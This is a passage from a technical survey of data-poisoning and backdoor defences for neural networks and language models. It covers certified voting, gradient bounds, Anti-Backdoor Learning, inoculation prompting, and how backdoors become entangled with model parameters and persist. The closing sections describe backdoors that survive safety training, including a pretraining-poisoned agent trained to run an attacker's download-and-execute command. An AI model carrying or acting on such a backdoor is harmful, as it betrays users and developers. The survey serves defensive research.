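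In practice the vote would probably withstand many more than 250 poisoned documents. The certificate is calculated as if one poisoned document could take over a model, but in the experiments 100 documents failed to do so. If a hash assigned documents to the 1,000 models, most models would receive none of the 250. An attacker who knew the hash could direct all 250 at one model, but would gain only one vote. If poisoning a small model also took about 250 documents, changing 250 votes would take about 62,500.

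### Bounding every model that training could reach

A developer who can't afford hundreds of models can try to certify a single one. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, calculate a range for each parameter that contains every value it could have reached under a given amount of poisoning. They call the method Abstract Gradient Training, and it runs alongside ordinary training:

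1. Start each parameter's range at its initial value, with no width.
2. For each sample in the batch, calculate the largest and smallest gradient it could have for any parameters within the current ranges.
3. Assume that up to n samples in the batch are poisoned, and replace the n gradients whose replacement does the most damage.
4. Move the ends of each range by the largest and smallest steps that could result.
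5. After the last batch, check whether every model within the ranges gives the same prediction. If so, the prediction has a certificate.

If the attacker may insert anything, the developer also has to clip each sample's gradient, because otherwise step 3 has no upper limit. With a batch of 100, a learning rate of 0.1 and gradients clipped to length 1, one poisoned sample can replace a gradient of −1 with +1, which changes the average by 0.02 and the step by 0.002. After 1,000 such batches, each end of the range could have moved outwards by 2. This figure excludes step 2, where the width of the ranges makes the clean samples' gradients uncertain too and widens the ranges further.

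The main weakness is that the ranges quickly become too wide to prove anything. The calculation assumes the worst for every parameter at once, although no real poison could have the worst effect on all of them. Sosnin and colleagues note that such bounds tend to weaken exponentially as the network gets deeper. To get useful results, developers often have to train with larger batches or for fewer passes over the data than usual. The limit of n poisoned samples also applies per batch, so a developer who doesn't know which batches contain the 250 documents has to allow for poison in all of them.

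The method worked best on small networks and in fine-tuning. In one test, Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned the last part of a small classifier of retinal scans to recognise a new abnormality, with 3,000 images of it in each batch of 6,000. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original model's until about 600 labels per batch could be wrong. On MNIST with changed labels, the method never certified more than DPA, although DPA needed 3,000 models for that comparison. Computing the bounds usually took less than twice as long as ordinary training. For a large language model, with dozens of layers and many thousands of steps, the ranges would almost certainly be too wide to be useful.

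### Certifying generated text

A certificate for a classifier covers one choice among a few classes, but a language model makes hundreds of choices in a row, each from tens of thousands of tokens and each dependent on the ones before. If poisoned data changes the third token, a certificate for the fourth no longer applies, because the models voted on the fourth token using text that contained the original third token.

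In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have all the models vote on each token before any of them continues to the next. The smallest certificate among the tokens then covers the whole passage. They also distinguish stability, which guarantees that no token changes, from validity, which guarantees that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output, even if other wording changes.

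Validity is easier to certify than stability. In the earlier example, 50 models voted 35 to 11, and an attacker can put the runner-up first by changing 12 or 13 votes. If the harmful token received no votes, the attacker needs 18 changes to make it win, because after 17 it still trails the leader 18 to 17. The prediction is therefore stable against 11 or 12 changed votes and valid against 17.

In their largest experiment, models chose which software tool to call. They split 50,000 training examples among 500 copies of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open language model with about a billion parameters, and fine-tuned each copy on 100 examples. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. For the median test request, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 249 examples (0.5% of the data) to produce a different valid tool call, which is close to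 the maximum possible with 500 votes. Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per request instead of 0.3. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made this about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median number of examples an attacker would have to corrupt fell to 163.

The figure of 249 covers only the fine-tuning examples, although it is very close to the 250 documents that poisoned the pretrained models. All 500 copies started from the same pretrained model. If that model already had a backdoor, the copies would probably all share it, and the vote could return the attacker's output with a large certificate. Jia and colleagues also assumed a clean pretrained model when they found that starting from a pretrained network greatly improved bagging's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

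Preference training was harder to certify. Ghitu and Wicker used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. For each of three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, they split a public preference dataset among 20 copies.

| Guarantee | One corrupted pair | Nine corrupted pairs |
|---|---|---|
| First token cannot change, plain DPA | 86–95% of prompts | 10–46% of prompts |
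| Average length that cannot change, plain DPA | about 6 tokens | 0.5 tokens or less |
| Average length before a given unsafe answer could appear | 20–25 tokens | 8–9 tokens |

Six tokens is about half a sentence. Adding a run-off between the two leading tokens raised this to about eight tokens with one corrupted pair, but the figure was only about one token with nine corrupted pairs.

The vote worked much better against an actual attack. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than any certificate from 20 models could cover. They used an existing attack that injects a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration, into the models' answers. In the worst case, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% against the vote. The vote lowered the success rate in all 24 comparisons. Nobody had adapted the attack to voting, so a better one might do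 more damage.

Other recent proofs about preference data do not guarantee the model's answers. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who reverses at most K preferences. Its method removes or gives less weight to the K pairs that most affect training, with a proven limit on how far the remaining reversals can bias the gradient. Like SEVER's guarantee, this limits an average over the data, and a small bias in the gradient can still change the answer to a particular prompt. Ghitu and Wicker cite 2025 work by Bose and others on certifying models that keep learning from new data, with applications to training on human feedback, but they found no earlier method that certified generated text against poisoned training data.

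## Training methods aimed at backdoors

Voting works against every kind of poison but requires many models. Other defences train a single model and exploit the way networks learn backdoors. None of these single-model defences provides a certificate, so the evidence for them comes from tests against known attacks.

### Networks often learn backdoors early

A backdoor can break trimmed training's assumption that models fit poisoned data badly. In a typical image backdoor, every poisoned image has the same trigger and the same label, so one simple rule fits them all. Recognising a bird, by contrast, takes many features, because birds appear in different poses and against different backgrounds.

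In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 once for each of nine attacks, with 10% of the images poisoned. In all nine, the average loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. In six, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data. Trimming the highest-loss images at that point would have discarded clean images and kept the poisoned ones.

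Shen and Sanghavi stopped backdoors by removing the images with the highest loss early in training, but they poisoned only 0.5% of the images. Li and colleagues found that the loss on poisoned images falls faster when there are more of them, which may explain why trimming worked at such a low poisoning rate. A developer who doesn't know how much of the data is poisoned can't tell whether the poisoned images will have the highest losses or the lowest.

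Dropping the images with the lowest loss doesn't work either. The loss on poisoned images falls rapidly on average, but some still have a high loss and stay in the training set, and several attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. After about 20 passes through the data, many clean images have a low loss too.

### Anti-Backdoor Learning

The defence that Li and colleagues propose uses the early fall in loss to find a few poisoned images, then trains the network against them. In their experiments, training lasted 100 passes:

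1. For the first 20 passes, hold each image's loss near a threshold of 0.5. If an image's loss drops below the threshold, reverse its gradient so that training pushes the loss back up. Poisoned images tend to fall below the threshold anyway, because the network learns them so quickly.
2. Set aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss.
3. For the other 80 passes, minimise the average loss on the remaining images minus the average loss on the images set aside.

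The minus sign in step 3 makes the network unlearn the images set aside. With 10% poison, CIFAR-10 contains 5,000 poisoned images. Only 500 images are set aside, so at least 4,500 poisoned images stay in the ordinary training data. But the formula subtracts one average from another, which gives each image set aside 99 times the weight of any other image. If all 500 are poisoned, the remaining 4,500 make up only 9% of the images in the other average. Because the poisoned images share a target class, unlearning the link between the trigger and that class on 500 of them weakens it for the rest.

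| Dataset | Attack success rate, without → with the defence | Clean accuracy, without → with | Clean accuracy if nothing is poisoned, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ten attacks | 97.7% → 7.7% | 83.6% → 84.8% | 89.1% → 88.4% |
| GTSRB, five attacks | 99.4% → 7.3% | 96.8% → 95.3% | 97.9% → 96.4% |
| Part of ImageNet, four attacks | 99.6% → 6.0% | 85.5% → 86.9% | 89.9% → 88.3% |

Some results were weaker than the averages. An attack that blends a faint second image into the whole picture still succeeded 16–25% of the time, perhaps because clean photographs can contain similar patterns. The defence held up surprisingly well with half of CIFAR-10 poisoned, cutting the success rate of four attacks from 100% to between 5% and 27%. With 70% poisoned, however, two of the four still succeeded more than 60% of the time.

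### Learning features without labels

A network can be viewed as a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a small classifier, which turns those numbers into a label. Ordinary training uses the labels to adjust both parts. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) found in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* that the extractor then places poisoned images in a cluster of their own, which makes it easy for the classifier to give them the attacker's label.

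Their defence separates the two parts:

1. Train the extractor without any labels. It learns to give similar features to distorted versions of the same image, and the distortions also damage many triggers. A marked bird with the label "horse" ends up near the other birds.
2. Freeze the extractor and train the classifier on all the labels. The marked bird now has a high loss, because its features resemble a bird's and its label says "horse".
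3. Keep the labels of the half of the data with the lowest loss and delete the others. Fine-tune the whole network on both halves, using the second half as unlabelled images.

Trimmed training assumes that a model fits poisoned data poorly. The first stage therefore restores that condition, and the second stage relies on it. Huang and colleagues poisoned 5% of the images, or 2.5% for the clean-label attack.

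| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Attack success rate, without → with the defence | Clean accuracy, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Small square | 100% → 1.0% | 94.9% → 92.4% |
| Faint second image | 98.3% → 1.7% | 94.1% → 92.2% |
| Slight warping of the image | 98.6% → 0.4% | 94.3% → 91.2% |
| Clean-label, two versions | 99% → 0.3% or less | 95% → 90–91% |

When the team trained the extractor with labels and left the other stages unchanged, the attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time, so learning without labels is essential to the defence. The defence also depends mainly on this step against clean-label poison, where the label matches the image and the loss gives little sign of poisoning. Accuracy was about 82% after the second stage, and the final fine-tuning recovered around ten percentage points. Even at its best settings, DP-SGD did much worse on the first three attacks, with 44–53% accuracy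 and attack success rates of 15–40%.

Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the defence and had the entire clean dataset. The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time against ordinary training and 1.0% of the time against their defence. Other researchers had begun to study attacks on label-free learning itself, but Huang and colleagues did not test any.

### A branch that absorbs the backdoor

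*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also makes use of early learning. It adds a shallow branch that runs from the input straight to the classifier, alongside the main network. The shallow branch learns simple patterns quickly, so it picks up the trigger first. Extra terms in the loss then push the two branches towards different features and different predictions, and the developer deletes the shallow branch after training. Unlike some other methods that confine chosen data to chosen parameters, this one doesn't require the developer to say which data is suspect.

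The final prediction during training is a weighted average of the two branches, and the weights affect both clean accuracy and the attack success rate. With equal weights, the simplest attack never succeeded, but clean accuracy was only 82%, because deleting one branch also removed some useful knowledge. Giving the main network 90% of the weight raised accuracy to 89% but also raised the attack success rate to 92%. Zhu and colleagues therefore set the weights separately for each image, giving more weight to whichever branch is less certain. Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 0.5% against the full method and 91% against the same two-branch network without the extra loss terms.

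These defences may reduce accuracy even when the training data contains no poison. On clean CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues report 91.2% accuracy without a defence, 90.4% with their own method, and only about 70% with either Anti-Backdoor Learning or decoupled training. They say accuracy falls further with the older methods because these always treat part of the data as poisoned. But Li and colleagues' 2021 paper reports 88.4% for Anti-Backdoor Learning with the same type of network. Zhu and colleagues were comparing rivals with their own method, and several of their figures for Anti-Backdoor Learning are identical to those in the 2021 paper, so their table may mix new runs with copied results. The loss of accuracy on each harmless dataset could be anything from one percentage point to about twenty.

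Earlier defences for text classifiers used a similar trap during fine-tuning, in which shallow layers or a small model absorbed the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues consider defending at that stage an easier problem, because a clean pretrained model already tends to separate poisoned samples from ordinary ones.

### Simulating poison during training

Adversarial training is a standard defence against inputs that an attacker has altered to fool a finished model. The developer generates such inputs during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, applied the same idea to poisoned training data. For each batch, the training program does the following:

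1. Split the batch at random into stand-ins for poison, usually about three quarters of the images, and stand-ins for the attacker's targets.
2. Pick a wrong label for the targets.
3. Use a known attack to alter the first group slightly, so that training on it would push the current model towards the wrong label.
4. Train on both groups with their original labels.

The developer can tailor the simulated poison to the model being trained, while a real attacker has to use a substitute model. The team tested the defence on CIFAR-10. Where possible, the attackers in these tests knew about the defence and prepared their poison on a model trained in the same way. For the results in the table, the developer simulated the same attack that the attacker used.

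| Attack | Part of the network trained | Attack success rate, without → with the defence | Clean accuracy, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaPoison | All, from scratch | 69.5% → 10% | 86.1% → 81.3% |
| Gradient matching | All, from scratch | 90% → 0% | 92.0% → 88.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | All, from a pretrained network | 80% → 0% | 91.9% → 88.5% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 100% → 10% | 92.0% → 88.6% |
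| Backdoor with a hidden trigger | Last layer only | 55.6% → 24.8% | 86.1% → 86.4% |

The first four rows show targeted attacks on a single image, mostly with 20 trials each. Zero successes in 20 trials is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. The defence typically lowered accuracy by three to five percentage points and made training much slower. Training from scratch against gradient matching took over four hours instead of 16 minutes.

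Filters were a better choice than training on simulated poison in one case, the Bullseye Polytope attack with only the last layer trained. Two filters stopped every attack, kept accuracy above 91% and took less than ten minutes, while training on simulated poison took 40 minutes. However, the filters had favourable settings, including the exact number of poisoned images, which a real developer would not know.

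The developer also has to choose which attack to simulate. Training against gradient matching gave good protection against several other attacks that make slight changes across an image. Protection against visible triggers depended more on the choice of simulated attack. Geiping and colleagues planted a 4 × 4 pixel trigger, either random noise or a small Firefox logo, in 5% of the training images and varied the patches used in the simulation.

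| Patches in the simulation | Success of the noise trigger | Success of the logo trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 79.7% |
| Random noise | 29.8% | 66.1% |
| Pieces of other training images | 25.8% | 25.6% |

Training on noise barely helped against the logo trigger. Training on pieces of other images worked against both triggers, with almost no loss of accuracy or extra time, but roughly one attack in four still succeeded. Searching for the most harmful possible patch took six hours and did little better than no defence. The experiment covered only two small triggers in a fixed corner of the image, so protection against a very different trigger could be weaker.

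### Inoculation prompting

Because language models can follow a description of a behaviour, developers have another way to influence what a model learns from bad data. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the fine-tuning samples, then leave it out when people use the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently developed the same technique in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*.

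In a simple demonstration, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all in Spanish and in capital letters. They added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training sample. Without the instruction, the fine-tuned model answered in English, though still often in capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising during training. A model that already expects Spanish has a small loss on the choice of language, so the gradient does little to change its general habits.

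The backdoor experiment used 12,000 programming samples. Half paired a request containing a trigger with code that had security flaws, and the rest paired a request without the trigger with secure code. Fine-tuning on insecure code can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also gives harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code. In this experiment, the fine-tuned model gave such answers when the trigger was present.

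Tan and colleagues tried five instructions. The three that mentioned a trigger greatly reduced the trigger's effect on the finished model. One of these named the trigger and described the assistant as malicious only when it appeared. Another replaced the trigger's name with "an unusual token", and the third mentioned only an unusual behaviour that depended on an unusual token. The other two instructions described malice or unusual behaviour without mentioning any trigger, and they worked much less well.

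The developer therefore doesn't need to know the trigger or which samples are poisoned, but does need to suspect a backdoor and guess what kind of trigger it has. Many triggers would be poorly described as "an unusual token". *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), a paper on defensive poisoning for instruction-tuned models, lists earlier attacks triggered by sentence structure, writing style, and the way a particular model paraphrases text. Tan and colleagues found that more accurate descriptions gave better protection, so a wrong guess could leave the backdoor largely intact.

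Half the samples in the experiment were poisoned, which is also far from realistic. If only 100 samples in 100,000 contained the trigger, the model would have few chances to connect the instruction with the behaviour it describes. Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instructions that most strongly bring out the unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning, since those protect best. That works for a known problem such as flattery, but a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't test which instructions bring it out.

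### The inoculated behaviour can reappear

Inoculation does not prevent the model from learning the behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that other instructions could bring it out fairly easily, including one that was about writing code and did not ask for harmful answers. They suggest that the model may learn to show the behaviour only in certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) similarly reports that GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious gave misaligned answers under various system prompts, some of them benign. The defence can therefore replace a general fault with a conditional one, and the training instruction may itself become a trigger.

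Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, reduced this leakage with a small set of samples known to be clean. They repeated these samples to raise their share of the training data from 5% to 25%, and paired them with varied instructions that did not ask for the unwanted behaviour. All other samples kept the inoculation instruction. The clean samples gave the model examples of good behaviour in ordinary contexts.

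They tested this on six combinations of model and trait, using models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. It caused less leakage than plain inoculation in all six, and on average it preserved more of the behaviour the developer wanted. Even a clean set of 1% helped if the developer repeated it often enough. Treating a bad sample as clean increased leakage substantially, while inoculating a clean sample made little difference, so a developer should accept only samples very likely to be clean.

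The tests used faults such as flattery and dangerous medical advice, which appeared in most of the training samples, rather than backdoors planted by an attacker. A hidden backdoor would make the selection harder, because a clean-label poisoned sample could pass as clean and the developer would repeat it many times. The models also still showed the unwanted behaviour when a prompt explicitly asked for it. Replacing up to half of the bad answers under the inoculation instruction with clean ones reduced this behaviour roughly in proportion, but did not eliminate it.

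### Why pretraining offers no comparable signal

Anti-Backdoor Learning depends on seeing the same images many times. In pretraining, a model typically sees most documents about once, so each document has a single loss, measured before the model has learned from it, and the developer can't tell how quickly that loss would have fallen. The developer could measure the losses again at later points in training, but measuring takes roughly a third as much computation as training on the same text. Measuring the whole corpus three times would about double the computation for the run.

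A backdoor may also not be learned early in pretraining. If 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly through a run like those of Souly and colleagues, the model has seen only 100 of them when the run is 40% complete. In their tests, 100 was too few to create a backdoor. By that point the model has already learned a great deal of ordinary language, so the backdoor probably forms after many harmless patterns, whereas in the image experiments it formed before them.

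Even a complete set of loss curves might not reveal this backdoor. Random gibberish stays hard to predict after the model has learned to produce it, so the poisoned documents would not have unusually low losses, whereas licence texts and other repeated passages would. Setting aside the 1% of documents with the lowest loss would remove about 1.5 million documents from the largest run, with at least 6,000 clean documents for every poisoned one. Training against all of these documents would teach the model to get ordinary text wrong.

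Decoupled training does not transfer directly to pretraining either, because pretraining text has no separate labels to remove. The model learns to predict the same words it reads. Inoculation is easier to imagine in pretraining, since a developer can add a description to any document, but Tan and colleagues tested it only in supervised fine-tuning.

The premise that models learn poisoned samples early suits fine-tuning better. Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for several passes, and in one of the tests by Souly and colleagues 10% of the samples were poisoned, the same share as in most of the image experiments. A developer could easily record a loss curve for every sample. But a model also quickly learns a standard greeting or a fixed answer format, so a rapid fall in loss would justify inspecting a sample but not assuming it is poisoned.

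## How poisoned data becomes entangled with model parameters

If poison gets past both the filters and the training method, the model has already learned from it. Hershkovitz infers from the entanglement of poison with the parameters that a remedy may then be possible only during or after training, but he gives no mechanism. Cleaning the dataset no longer helps the finished model, but his claim doesn't imply that the developer has to retrain it. Hershkovitz calls retraining on verified clean data the most reliable remedy but doesn't say it is the only one.

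"Entangled" can refer to three problems, which have different consequences for repair. First, later training steps depend on earlier ones, so a developer can't simply subtract a poisoned sample's contribution. Second, a poisoned behaviour may depend on the same parts of the network as useful behaviour. Third, the poisoned behaviour may survive further training on clean data.

### Subtracting a poisoned step

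If a developer learns that one training sample came from an attacker, subtracting the change that sample made to the parameters does not repair the model. This is true even if the developer recorded every update during training and so knows the exact change, and even if the model has only one parameter.

In a simple example, a model has one parameter, w, which is also its prediction. The loss for a sample with value y is ½(w − y)², so the gradient is w − y. With a learning rate of 0.5, each step moves w halfway to y. Training starts with w = 0 and uses one poisoned sample with y = 10, then two clean samples with y = 2.

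| Step | w with the poison | w without the poison |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Poisoned sample, y = 10 | 5 | step skipped |
| First clean sample, y = 2 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Second clean sample, y = 2 | 2.75 | 1.5 |

The poison raised the final value by 1.25. If the developer subtracts the recorded poisoned step of 5, the result is −2.25, which is three times as far from the correct value as the unrepaired model's value was.

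The subtraction overcorrects because the clean samples have already undone most of the damage. The two runs were 5 apart after the poisoned step, and each clean step halved the gap, so the right correction is 5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. The record has no separate entry for this undoing because it is part of the clean samples' updates. For example, the first clean sample lowered w by 1.5 in the poisoned run, but without the poison it would have raised w by 1.

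The poison's effect also depends on its position in the training order. It would have raised the final value by 2.25 if it had come between the two clean samples, and by 4.25 if it had come after both. Subtracting the recorded step gives the right answer only if the poison came last.

### Why the correction is harder for a neural network

In a model with many parameters, the gap between the two runs is a list of numbers. The Hessian H, the table of curvatures from the influence function formula, determines how each clean step changes that gap. If the loss is quadratic, as in the example, then after T clean steps

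remaining effect = (I − ηH_T) · … · (I − ηH₂) · (I − ηH₁) · poisoned step

Here η is the learning rate, H₁ to H_T are the Hessians of the losses in the clean steps, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers it multiplies unchanged. In the example, η is 0.5 and H is 1, so each factor is 0.5.

The effect of the poison fades at different speeds in different directions in parameter space. With a learning rate of 0.1, the effect halves at every step in a direction with a curvature of 5, and less than a millionth remains after 20 steps. In a direction with a curvature of 0.001, 37% remains after 10,000 steps. Backdoors probably involve directions of low curvature, because clean text rarely contains the trigger.

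When the loss is quadratic, the Hessians don't depend on the parameters, so the developer can calculate the product from the clean data and make the right correction. In a neural network, the Hessians change with the parameters, and the poisoned and clean runs pass through different parameters.

A model that multiplies its input by w twice, like a network with two very simple layers, already has this problem. For an input of 1, its output is w². Suppose training starts at w = 1 with a learning rate of 0.1 and uses a poisoned sample with y = 4, then a clean one with y = 1. Without the poisoned sample, w stays at 1 because the prediction is already correct. With it, w moves to 1.6, and the clean sample brings it back to about 1.10, so the remaining effect is 0.10. But the curvature at w = 1.6 is 13.36, so the formula gives an effect of 0.6 × (1 − 0.1 × 13.36), or about −0.20. Subtracting this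 estimate moves w to 1.30, further from the correct value of 1 than before.

The formula becomes exact again if H is the average curvature between the two runs' parameters. In the example, this average is 8.32, which gives the correct effect of 0.10. But to calculate this average, the developer needs the clean run's parameters, which the formula is supposed to find.

Even an approximate correction would take a lot of computation. Software can multiply a vector by a Hessian without constructing the full matrix, but each multiplication takes at least as much work as computing a gradient. If the poisoned data entered near the start of training, the correction would take about as long as repeating the training run.

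Two common features of language-model training further entangle poisoned data with model parameters. Many optimisers scale each step by running averages of earlier gradients, so a poisoned gradient also changes the size of later steps. When training clips a batch's average gradient, a large poisoned gradient can shrink the contribution of every clean sample in that batch.

Because each update depends on the ones before it, a developer cannot remove the effect of poisoned data exactly by subtracting its updates. To obtain the model that clean data would have produced, the developer has to repeat every step from the first poisoned sample onwards, either in a new run or by replaying the old one from logs. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random, as in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, the first appears on average after about 0.4% of the run, so the developer would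 have to repeat nearly all of it.

Poison can remain entangled with the parameters in this way even after it stops doing harm. If ten clean samples had followed the poison in the one-parameter example, the remaining effect would have been about 0.005, but subtracting the recorded step of 5 would still have ruined the model.

### Backdoors that use ordinary parts of the network

A large language model consists of dozens of layers, each containing attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the MLP then transforms the information at each token. Deleting the components a backdoor uses also damages any useful behaviour that depends on them, so a developer could remove the backdoor this way and leave the rest of the model intact only if the two didn't share components.

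In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for such sharing in Gaperon, a family of models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers had planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French, and another makes it switch to German.

The team used activation patching, which tests a component by replacing its output with the output it has on a different input:

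1. Give the model an English passage followed by a fake trigger, a similar Latin phrase that has no special effect.
2. Replace the output of one attention head with its average output in runs with the real trigger.
3. Measure how much more likely the model becomes to continue in French or German.
4. Repeat for every head, and list the ten with the largest effect.

The team repeated the procedure without a trigger, comparing English passages with their translations, to find the heads that normally handle language. Three to six of the top ten trigger heads, depending on the model and the language, were also among the top ten language heads. If the two lists were unrelated, they would usually have no heads in common.

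Information about the trigger formed in the first 7.5% to 25% of the network's depth. The early layers may detect the trigger phrase, and the model's ordinary language heads may then do most of the remaining processing. This might also help explain why backdoors need so few poisoned samples, since the model only has to learn to link a phrase to something it can already do.

In German, deleting the shared heads made text harder to predict both after the trigger and after an ordinary German passage, so a developer who removed the backdoor this way would also damage the model's German. In French, deleting them had no significant effect in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models saw so much French in training that French is a default for them. A head's high rank in the patching test therefore doesn't prove that the model needs it.

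Backdoors that switch the output language may also be unusually likely to reuse existing components, because the models could already write fluent French and German. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors do the same or need their own components.

### Attempts to isolate a backdoor

Other results suggest that a backdoor can depend on a small enough part of a model to be removed. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two chat models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on sets of 1,000 samples, 10% of them poisoned. They planted three kinds of backdoor, which made the models label world news as sport, refuse every request, or comply with harmful requests. They then ranked the attention heads with a form of activation patching and reported that disabling about 3% of them could cut the attack success rate by more than 90%.

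That figure does not hold for all three backdoors. A LessWrong post, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, repeats the experiment with the backdoor that makes the models refuse, and quotes the original results. In the original experiment, disabling 32 heads (about 3% of Llama's 1,024) still left an attack success rate of 69.5% in Llama and 90.6% in Qwen. The repeat experiment, on new requests, gave 65.2% and 74.2%.

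Even these figures overstate the repair, because they count only one exact refusal sentence as a successful attack. In Llama, 58 of 256 answers began with a variation such as "We are sorry". In the post's count of every kind of refusal, the backdoor still worked about 99% of the time. Disabling heads also made both models worse at ordinary requests, and in Qwen this began with only two heads disabled.

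A second method from Yu and colleagues had the same problem. It builds a "backdoor vector" from the average outputs of the most important heads and subtracts it from the model's internal activity. In the repeat experiment on Llama, this cut the measured attack success rate to below 5%, but 69.5% of the answers at the supposedly best layer were a slightly different refusal. The post covers only one of the three backdoors, so the original claim may hold better for the others.

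Similar experiments have also found single components that strongly affect a backdoor. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling the learned attention pattern of individual heads in key layers lowered the attack success rate by 38% to 60%. But a component can look important without controlling the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features, on an 8-billion-parameter model with a backdoor that switches its output to French. Three features in a late layer ranked among the 20 most important on 68% to 92% of prompts. Removing all three did not suppress the switch, and the share of French output rose from 71% to 77%. Such features can help produce French text without controlling whether the model switches to French.

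In an earlier study, *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) found that MLPs were more important to the backdoor than attention heads. They fine-tuned a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on data that was 3% poison, so that it produced toxic text after a trigger. The backdoor worked 29% of the time. Replacing the output of one MLP with its average cut this to 13–19% for the most important early layers, and replacing two at once cut it to 12%. In a toy model with 338,000 parameters, replacing any one of the three MLPs removed the behaviour completely.

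Lamparth and Reuel also froze one MLP at a time during the poisoned fine-tuning. The attack success rate fell to between 12% and 14% for each of four layers, including layers 13, 16 and 22. But in the model trained without freezing, disabling anything after layer 8 had little effect on the backdoor. The backdoor's location therefore seems to depend partly on which parameters training can change, so a developer can't assume that the same layer will be responsible in another model.

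Some of the disagreement between these studies arises because they examined different parts of the model. Lasnier et al. and Yu et al. ranked attention heads, while Lamparth and Reuel compared whole attention modules with MLPs. The studies also used different models and planted different behaviours, and only the Gaperon backdoors were introduced during pretraining.

These results give developers good reason to expect that removing components will leave part of a backdoor in place, damage useful behaviour, or both. Retraining may not be the only alternative, because further training can change what a shared component does without deleting it. Sharing might even help, since Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* that training a model to ignore one trigger can weaken backdoors with other triggers.

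### Poison that survives clean training

Post-training may not remove poison left over from pretraining, even though it changes a language model's behaviour substantially. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) gave an early reason to think so by showing that backdoors could survive safety training on clean data. The team had deliberately fine-tuned those backdoors into the models, so the experiment didn't show that a small amount of poison in a pretraining corpus could create backdoors that also survive.

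Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They poisoned a small fraction of the pretraining data and found harmful behaviours that survived both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Such behaviours do not always survive, however. Pythia's German-switching backdoor, for example, nearly disappeared.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor through a much fuller training process. They built agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a user's computer. The planted behaviour was running a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then applied supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean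 data.

Hu and colleagues tested two triggers: a rare string of characters and a family of ordinary-looking file paths that could occur in a user's own request. For each of about 1,000 prompts, they generated 32 answers and counted the attack as successful if at least one contained the malicious command. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Trigger and model size | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
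|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| File path, 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| File path, 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string, 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Rare string, 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Rare string, 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 attempts suits an agent that may meet the trigger many times, but it gives higher percentages than a single attempt would. With one attempt, the finished 4-billion-parameter model ran the malicious command 50.9% of the time after the file path and 1.8% after the rare string. Results also varied a lot between runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model and the file path, the final figure ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

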